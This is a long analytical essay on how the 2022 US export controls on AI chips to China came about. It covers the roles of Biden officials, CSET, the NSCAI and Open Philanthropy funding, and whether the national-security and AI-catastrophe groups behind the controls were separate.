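House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 August. China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding waters, and nearly 200 of its aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone in the week after the visit. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. BIS announced the full rule on 7 October.

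Officials give different accounts of how much the visit mattered. One told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that it created an "enabling environment" and added urgency to work already under way, but that the controls were not a direct response. In October 2022 Estevez said only that the timing "just worked out" and that the rule was ready.

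The plan was already more than six months old at the time of the visit, so the visit cannot explain what the rule contained, but it probably made the rule easier to issue. Officials had expected the controls to damage relations with China, and they could do much less damage after August, when nearly all communication between the two governments had stopped. Officials still had a diplomatic reason to wait, because on 24 September Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed a possible meeting between Biden and Xi. BIS issued the rule two weeks later, before China had agreed to the meeting.

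### How far to trust the officials

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people who took part in them. Carnegie interviewed 33 former Biden officials and warns that its checks could not fully remove their "self-aggrandizements". In its acknowledgements, it thanks Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire, as well as Adeyemo, who was on the losing side, but not Raimondo or Estevez. The Wire China also quotes McGuire, and many of its sources are anonymous. Where the two accounts agree, they may rely on the same people.

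These officials also have a reason to stress their foresight. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the rule and made their interest in computing power look prophetic, and people tend to remember being more certain than they were. Buchanan's article and Khan's reports are a good check on such recollections, because they were public before either of them joined the government.

The officials are most believable when they credit others. Sullivan told The Wire China that the first Trump administration had pioneered this kind of restriction when it kept ASML's EUV machines from China, and that his own team built on that approach. McGuire said that the Trump administration had discovered how to use the FDPR against Huawei, and that he and his colleagues expanded it from one company to a whole country.

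Estevez spoke at the time, so hindsight did not affect his account, but he was defending a new rule. He presented the rule as part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July, although the NSC had a plan by late 2021. He also said no company had told him the rule would ruin its business, a much calmer description than former officials gave later.

### The record against the four tests

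The evidence is strongest that the ideas reached the government through people. Chhabra, whom several former officials called a key architect of the policy, ran the directorate that pushed for the controls, and Khan and McGuire worked in it. Sullivan remembers staff "banging on my door" to keep long-term work such as the chip controls from getting lost among the crises. When Buchanan made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied that Buchanan had worked out the theory but the government was dealing with practice. Buchanan largely agreed. He told ChinaTalk that he and others had settled the theory in 2019 and 2020, and that getting the government to act was the slow part.

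It is harder to show that research got them their jobs. Sullivan may have chosen them because he already agreed with them. In 2019 he and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's chief Asia adviser, had declared the era of engagement with China over, and the instruction to work on equipment controls dates from the transition. Matheny's earlier career in intelligence would have made him a candidate for a senior post even without CSET. The case is stronger for Khan, an intellectual property lawyer, because his detailed work on the chip industry is the most likely reason the NSC hired him. McGuire would have been in government anyway, but the NSCAI had put him in charge of research on AI and national security.

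Research supplied the idea for some parts of the rule but not others. For equipment, officials already had the EUV precedent, and research contributed a wider scheme that showed which other machines mattered. McGuire told The Wire China that he and his colleagues saw the chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown the government could use it.

The idea of refusing AI chips to every buyer in China seems to have taken its final form inside the government, among people who had learned the subject at CSET and the NSCAI. Buchanan had suggested restricting certain processors in 2020, but Khan and Flynn had advised against broad limits on chips. The Wire China obscures this difference when it describes CSET's scholars as calling for tighter control of both chips and equipment. Khan later worked in the directorate that pushed for a policy his reports had argued against.

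One finding might pass the evidence test. The Treasury expected China to make its own advanced chips whatever the United States did. According to the Carnegie Endowment, research by CSET and the NSCAI showed that this would be very hard, mainly because China lacked the expertise to build the equipment. The finding bore directly on the dispute, but Carnegie does not show that it changed anyone's mind. The Treasury kept its view, and Biden's reported reason did not depend on how quickly China could build the equipment. The NSC's staff also assessed the supply chain themselves, and the best evidence on scaling came from OpenAI. The 2021 strategy paper might show what the staff relied on, but it remains internal.

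Research contributed least to the public justification. BIS defended the rule by pointing to weapons design, military planning and surveillance, which were familiar grounds for export controls. Buchanan said the administration talked about nuclear weapons and cryptology, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). Chhabra was more candid, telling ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been a big focus, but that nuclear modelling was the easiest use of the chips for people to understand. He added that China did use chips for nuclear modelling, but not on the scale that the controls affected.

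The official reasons were therefore true but incomplete, and they understate the influence of the argument about computing power. As a result, outsiders who doubted that AI would keep improving with scale had little chance to challenge that assumption before the government acted on it.

### Whether the rule would have come anyway

The United States would probably still have tightened controls on chipmaking equipment without CSET. Chhabra himself says that the first Trump administration started the effort with its actions against ZTE and Huawei. BIS was already reviewing controls on chips and tools in 2020. The Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up, and the Departments of State and Energy also supported controls. Estevez had spent much of his career at the Pentagon and said that Raimondo hired him partly for his national security outlook. The NSCAI also recommended equipment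 controls, which makes CSET less necessary but not national-security research as a whole, since the commission was part of that research.

Congress was moving in the same direction. The number of bills about China rose sixfold between 2013 and 2021, and both parties welcomed the October 2022 rule. Their approval is only limited evidence that Congress was ready to write such a rule itself. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, but four years later BIS still had no general limit on AI chip exports to China.

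None of these pressures led clearly to a ban on selling AI chips to every Chinese buyer. The Pentagon wanted to deny China's military the most advanced processors, but controls on military users might have satisfied it. The SMIC listing of 2020 shows how narrow a chip control could be when no one in the White House was pressing for more. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, called the complete end of AI chip sales one of the rule's biggest surprises. Industry analysts should have expected it if earlier policy had been heading there.

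The timing also depended on the group in the White House. Buchanan recalls that few people in government cared about AI in 2021 and 2022, when Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of their attention. Even with a plan ready and Sullivan's support, the group needed most of a year to get the rule issued. Without officials who thought computing power might decide the future of AI, the departments that wanted chip sales to continue would have had an easier case to make.

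The most likely alternative to the October 2022 rule is a later rule on AI chips, since other officials would soon have realized from ChatGPT that these chips mattered. Delaying only the chip controls by a year might have changed surprisingly little, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Delaying the rest of the rule would have mattered more, because Chinese fabs would have had American machines and engineers for another year, and Chinese designers could have had TSMC make their best AI chips for another year.

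In December 2022 Rasser and Wolf wrote that the administration had got the timing right. Later events give them some support, because Nvidia became a far more powerful opponent. Schneider put the company's value at about $500 billion when the group began its work and $5 trillion by late 2025. By then its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was negotiating directly with President Trump, who let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China. If officials had first tried to impose limits after the AI boom began, more of their colleagues would have believed that computing power was important, but they would also have had to take on one of the richest companies in the world.

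## How separate the two groups were

Several officials behind the October 2022 rule came from CSET, which got most of its money from a foundation that feared an AI catastrophe. Critics on the left and the right have concluded from this that people with that fear were behind the chip controls. But two groups with the same funder can want different things and use the same evidence for different ends.

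Much of the dispute concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and effort that do the most good. Many of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including any that AI might cause. Some are also longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

### Denying compute to China and overseeing its use

Someone who wants to keep China behind and someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe would both stop a smuggler from shipping chips to an unknown Chinese laboratory, but they would often disagree in other cases.

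| Situation | If the aim is to keep China behind | If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory trains a dangerous system | Export controls do not apply | The laboratory needs outside checks |
| A Chinese laboratory offers to accept inspections in return for chips | Refuse, because the chips still strengthen China | Consider it, if the inspections would work |
| The American lead grows by a year | Use the year to get further ahead | Use the year for safety work, or slow down |

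In April 2020, 59 researchers from universities, companies and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which proposed ways to check on AI developers. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify developers' claims about the safety of their systems, and each developer to be able to confirm that its competitors were not cutting corners.

Three of their ten recommendations concerned hardware. They wanted industry and academics to develop security features for AI chips. They also wanted at least one AI laboratory to measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project, so that others could judge whether such reporting would work more widely. Finally, they wanted governments to fund more computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims. None of the three recommendations would restrict exports, and the last would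 give more people access to computing power.

Some of CSET's work had a similar purpose. Khan, for example, wanted governments to be able to refuse chips to developers of unsafe AI. This would give developers a reason to behave well only if those who did could still buy chips. The October rule removed that incentive by applying a presumption of denial to every buyer in China.

People in the effective altruism movement began debating the rule online within about a week, and some were surprised by how strict it was. One participant welcomed it because it would slow Chinese developers and favour companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which had at least invested in safety. The same person worried that the United States could no longer use chips as leverage to get China to accept safety standards. Others feared that the rule would make war more likely or push China to invest even more in AI. One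 said it was bad news that the US government now seemed to believe in very powerful AI and to want it, when nobody knew how to make it safe.

These website comments do not show what leading researchers thought or knew in advance. Still, members of the movement disagreed about whether the rule was good, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had planned it together. But one commenter named CSET and CNAS as the leading think tanks that cared about existential risk from AI, so at least some people concerned about catastrophe regarded the national-security researchers as allies.

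### Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019 it recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET. According to its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

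Open Philanthropy expected governments to act on AI increasingly often, and wanted officials to have good advice when they did. It also worried that national-security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, as Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had argued in a CNAS report. Superiority is not the same as security, because it does not prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy thought some of the worst risks from AI were accidents, arms races, and first strikes by states afraid of losing their weapons. It warned that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse".

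Three and a half years later, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips, and former CSET staff helped put that aim into practice. Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would argue against something close to this, so the founding grant is poor evidence that the foundation was paying for chip controls.

Open Philanthropy evidently did not see the chip research as a reason to stop funding CSET. It gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, by which time Khan had published his whole strategy for controlling chipmaking tools. When a new agreement brought CSET's total funding above $100 million, CSET called the agreement a vote of confidence from its main funder in its work and policy outcomes. However, the strategy CSET had published by August 2021 still allowed chip sales to civilian buyers in China.

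Open Philanthropy had also said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and the foundation made its August grant anyway.

Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to $101.92 million. CSET had at least one other funder, the Hewlett Foundation, which gave the centre's programme on AI and cybersecurity $2 million in 2019 and another $3 million in March 2022, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. Buchanan directed that programme. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 percent of the money in these five grants. CSET might not have existed without a donor that feared an AI catastrophe, and in this respect the two groups were not separate.

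### People with ties to both groups

Matheny had worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to human survival. He had said that scientists and governments neglected the subject of human survival, and that it was hard to think of a more important one. Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in finding cost-effective ways to do as much good as possible. It also valued his government experience and security credentials, and thought the combination unique.

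Carrick Flynn was assistant director of FHI's Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford before he wrote about export controls at CSET. Before joining CSET as its first director of strategy, Helen Toner was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of the same Oxford center.

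The 2020 proposals have 59 authors, including four researchers from CSET and two from CNAS. Apart from the five lead authors, the author list is roughly in order of contribution.

| Author | Employer in April 2020 | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | CSET | 9 |
| Rebecca Kagan | CSET | 45 |
| Paul Scharre | CNAS | 50 |
| Martijn Rasser | CNAS | 52 |
| Carrick Flynn | CSET | 54 |
| Saif Khan | CSET | 57 |

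A seventh author, Andrew Lohn, was working at the RAND Corporation, another think tank, at the time. He later co-wrote CSET's study of whether growth in AI compute could last.

Khan and Flynn published their plan for keeping China dependent on foreign chips in the same month, so the two people who did most to develop CSET's chip strategy were in direct contact with catastrophic-risk researchers. It is unclear how much contact they had. Brundage and colleagues say that some authors contributed through a workshop in April 2019 or through later discussions, and that most of those named did not necessarily endorse everything in the report. Khan and Flynn appear low in the author list, which suggests that they contributed little.

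Buchanan, Chhabra and McGuire are not on the list, and none of them is known to have worked for a catastrophic-risk group before joining the government. Matheny, who had the strongest ties to catastrophic-risk research, left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rule came out. But he had hired Buchanan, one of the rule's main supporters. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that he did so under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month.

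### The race to artificial general intelligence

The two groups also relied on some of the same evidence. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he was convinced partly by the scaling paper from Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders include prominent effective altruists. The groups therefore did not reach their views about compute independently. But the paper was public, and anyone could accept its measurements without sharing its authors' worries. Buchanan says he came from research on cyber operations to AI, which he saw as a much larger subject.

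Officials have since given accounts of the role of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the controls that seem to conflict. They publicly justified the controls by citing weapons, codebreaking and surveillance, and Buchanan maintains that the controls were justified without any assumption about AGI. Yet the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that Biden officials considered technology restrictions essential to winning the race to AGI, and that they expected AGI to reshape economies, politics and war.

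Both can be true, because a policy can be worthwhile on modest assumptions while its supporters are mainly thinking about a more dramatic possibility. Suppose an official believes that the controls will cost the United States 10 units of value and bring 12 units of ordinary military benefit. The official also sees a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive soon, in which case the controls would be worth another 200 units. The net benefit is:

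- without AGI: 12 − 10 = 2
- with the chance of AGI: 12 + 0.10 × 200 − 10 = 22

This official can honestly say that the policy does not depend on AGI, although the chance of AGI accounts for 20 of the 22 units. A colleague who expects only 6 units of ordinary benefit gets −4 without AGI and 16 with it, so this colleague's decision depends entirely on AGI. The Treasury was sceptical about the ordinary benefits, so beliefs about AGI may have mattered most in the argument the public did not hear.

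The officials probably also differed among themselves. Carnegie does not say how many of them held this view, and it interviewed them after ChatGPT had made AGI a common topic. In 2025 Schneider asked Chhabra on ChinaTalk how much small probabilities of science-fiction outcomes had influenced policy. Chhabra talked about what AI could already do in programming and cyberattacks, and gave no estimate for 2022.

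Someone can believe in AGI without being a catastrophic-risk researcher. A person who wants the United States to win the race to AGI would see an American laboratory building it first as a success, and China building it first as the worst outcome. A person trying to prevent a catastrophe might consider the American laboratory dangerous, because its developers could lose control of the system wherever they built it.

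Buchanan said that a lead in compute gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He meant time for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, whereas a catastrophic-risk researcher might say the same thing and mean time to make AI safe. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans used better in the Second. He feared that America would likewise invent the technology and another country would learn to fight with it.

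Chip controls could still serve both aims. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety tests and still stay ahead, and fewer competitors may find it easier to agree on limits. This works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead, which conflicts with the goal of making the lead as large as possible. Controls may also convince China that it is in a race and make both countries hurry.

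The Biden administration's diplomacy with China suggests that officials did not see the controls mainly as protection against a catastrophe. If they had, they would have had good reason to start talking to China about safety much earlier than they did. Carnegie reports that AI safety entered the diplomacy late. In November 2024, two years after the rule and weeks before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

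### Critics who see a single network

In May 2023 Jacob Davis argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that longtermists had been key players in Biden's decision. His article, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, objected that the policy increased hostility between the US and China. Davis pointed to Matheny's and Flynn's time at FHI, CSET's publications, and Khan's move to the National Security Council. He also counted Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the NSCAI, as part of the movement. Jacobin repeated the claim in a sequel, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024).

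Davis was right about these careers, but he overlooked what CSET had recommended. He described Khan as repeatedly calling for chip controls, without mentioning that Khan wanted civilian sales to continue. Davis also thought the rule's language about weapons and surveillance could have come from a CSET paper, but the government had cited weapons as a reason since its 2015 supercomputer listings, four years before CSET opened. He dated the NSCAI's proposal for a two-generation lead to 2019, but the commission made it in 2021.

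Effective altruists discussed the article in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. One participant agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and found the rise in tensions worrying, but rejected much of the rest. They found no evidence for Davis's claims that the controls had caused both a shortage of chips and an oversupply. But they overestimated the controls' effect, predicting that the gap between the best chips and those Nvidia could sell to China would grow, when Nvidia's H800 was already a counterexample.

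The participants also argued about whether Schmidt was a longtermist. His defenders said he had done a great deal to speed up AI, which longtermists would hardly have taken as praise. One participant thought he saw AI rather like the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its competitors. Someone with that view can warn sincerely about the dangers of AI and still belong with those who want the United States to develop it first.

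Bordelon (2023) gave a better-documented account of the network in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation for Politico. The investigation found that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon that these fellows would turn attention from present harms, such as biased systems, towards speculative ones. They also feared that licences for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

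Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concerns about catastrophe. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Horizon's director said the programme did not select for belief in long-term AI risks. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview.

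Politico's investigation dealt mainly with licensing and the fellowships, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about the chip controls. The National Security Council had already drawn up its plan by the time Open Philanthropy set aside money for the first Horizon fellows in 2022. Politico also put CSET's grants for 2021 at $42 million, but Open Philanthropy's pages list $46.92 million. The Washington Examiner's total of $97 million for 2019 to 2021 is also about $5 million too low.

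#### Nvidia and the Trump administration

From 2025, people who wanted to sell more chips to China made the same accusation. Congress was considering a rule that would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to Chinese ones. Nvidia, which could have earned up to $50 billion from AI chip sales in China over the following year, blamed the proposal on "A.I. doomers", according to The New York Times' *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*. Effective altruists may have supported the rule, but its Senate sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, called it an "America First" measure to keep American chips from the country's enemies.

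David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025). In early 2026 he wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, in a post that had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026).

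Of the five officials from CSET and the NSCAI with the closest ties to the chip controls, Sacks's description fits Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic. Khan went to IFP, McGuire to the Council on Foreign Relations and Buchanan to Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies. Matheny had left much earlier to run RAND, though in 2023 he became one of the five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic. Sacks was speaking of Biden's AI staff in general, so his description may fit others better.

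The most serious version of the charge concerns money. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors cannot get chips. The Washington Examiner noted that Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House around that time. But Buchanan's article on compute, the CSET study of AI chips and Khan's full strategy had all appeared by January 2021, before the investment could have motivated them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

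The Examiner also wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. The administration rescinded only the AI Diffusion Rule, which CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) treats as separate from the controls of October 2022.

### Working together after 2022

The October rule gave the government a technical definition of an advanced AI chip and a licensing system for exporting such chips. Once it was in force, both groups could propose changes to an existing policy, and both wanted to know who had large numbers of these chips.

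Ties between people in the two groups also grew closer. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, by then led by Matheny, $5.5 million to study potential risks from advanced AI. Scharre of CNAS, who had received a grant from the foundation in 2020, came to support licences for advanced AI, Bordelon reported. CSET's executive director testified in the Senate about long-term risks alongside a RAND researcher. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, Janet Egan of CNAS and Lennart Heim of RAND analysed it together for Lawfare.

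Anthropic also adopted the national-security argument. In 2025 it called for stronger chip controls and described Chinese smuggling methods, and Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", as *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports. Anthropic credited the first Trump administration with recognising that AI would be central to competition with China, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* shows that Chhabra, after joining the company, also defended the controls by citing threats to American troops and infrastructure. By then, people's arguments for chip controls no longer showed which group they belonged to.

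Oversight of American developers remained harder to agree on. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed. This threshold applied to American laboratories, which catastrophic-risk researchers cared about and export controls could not cover. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.
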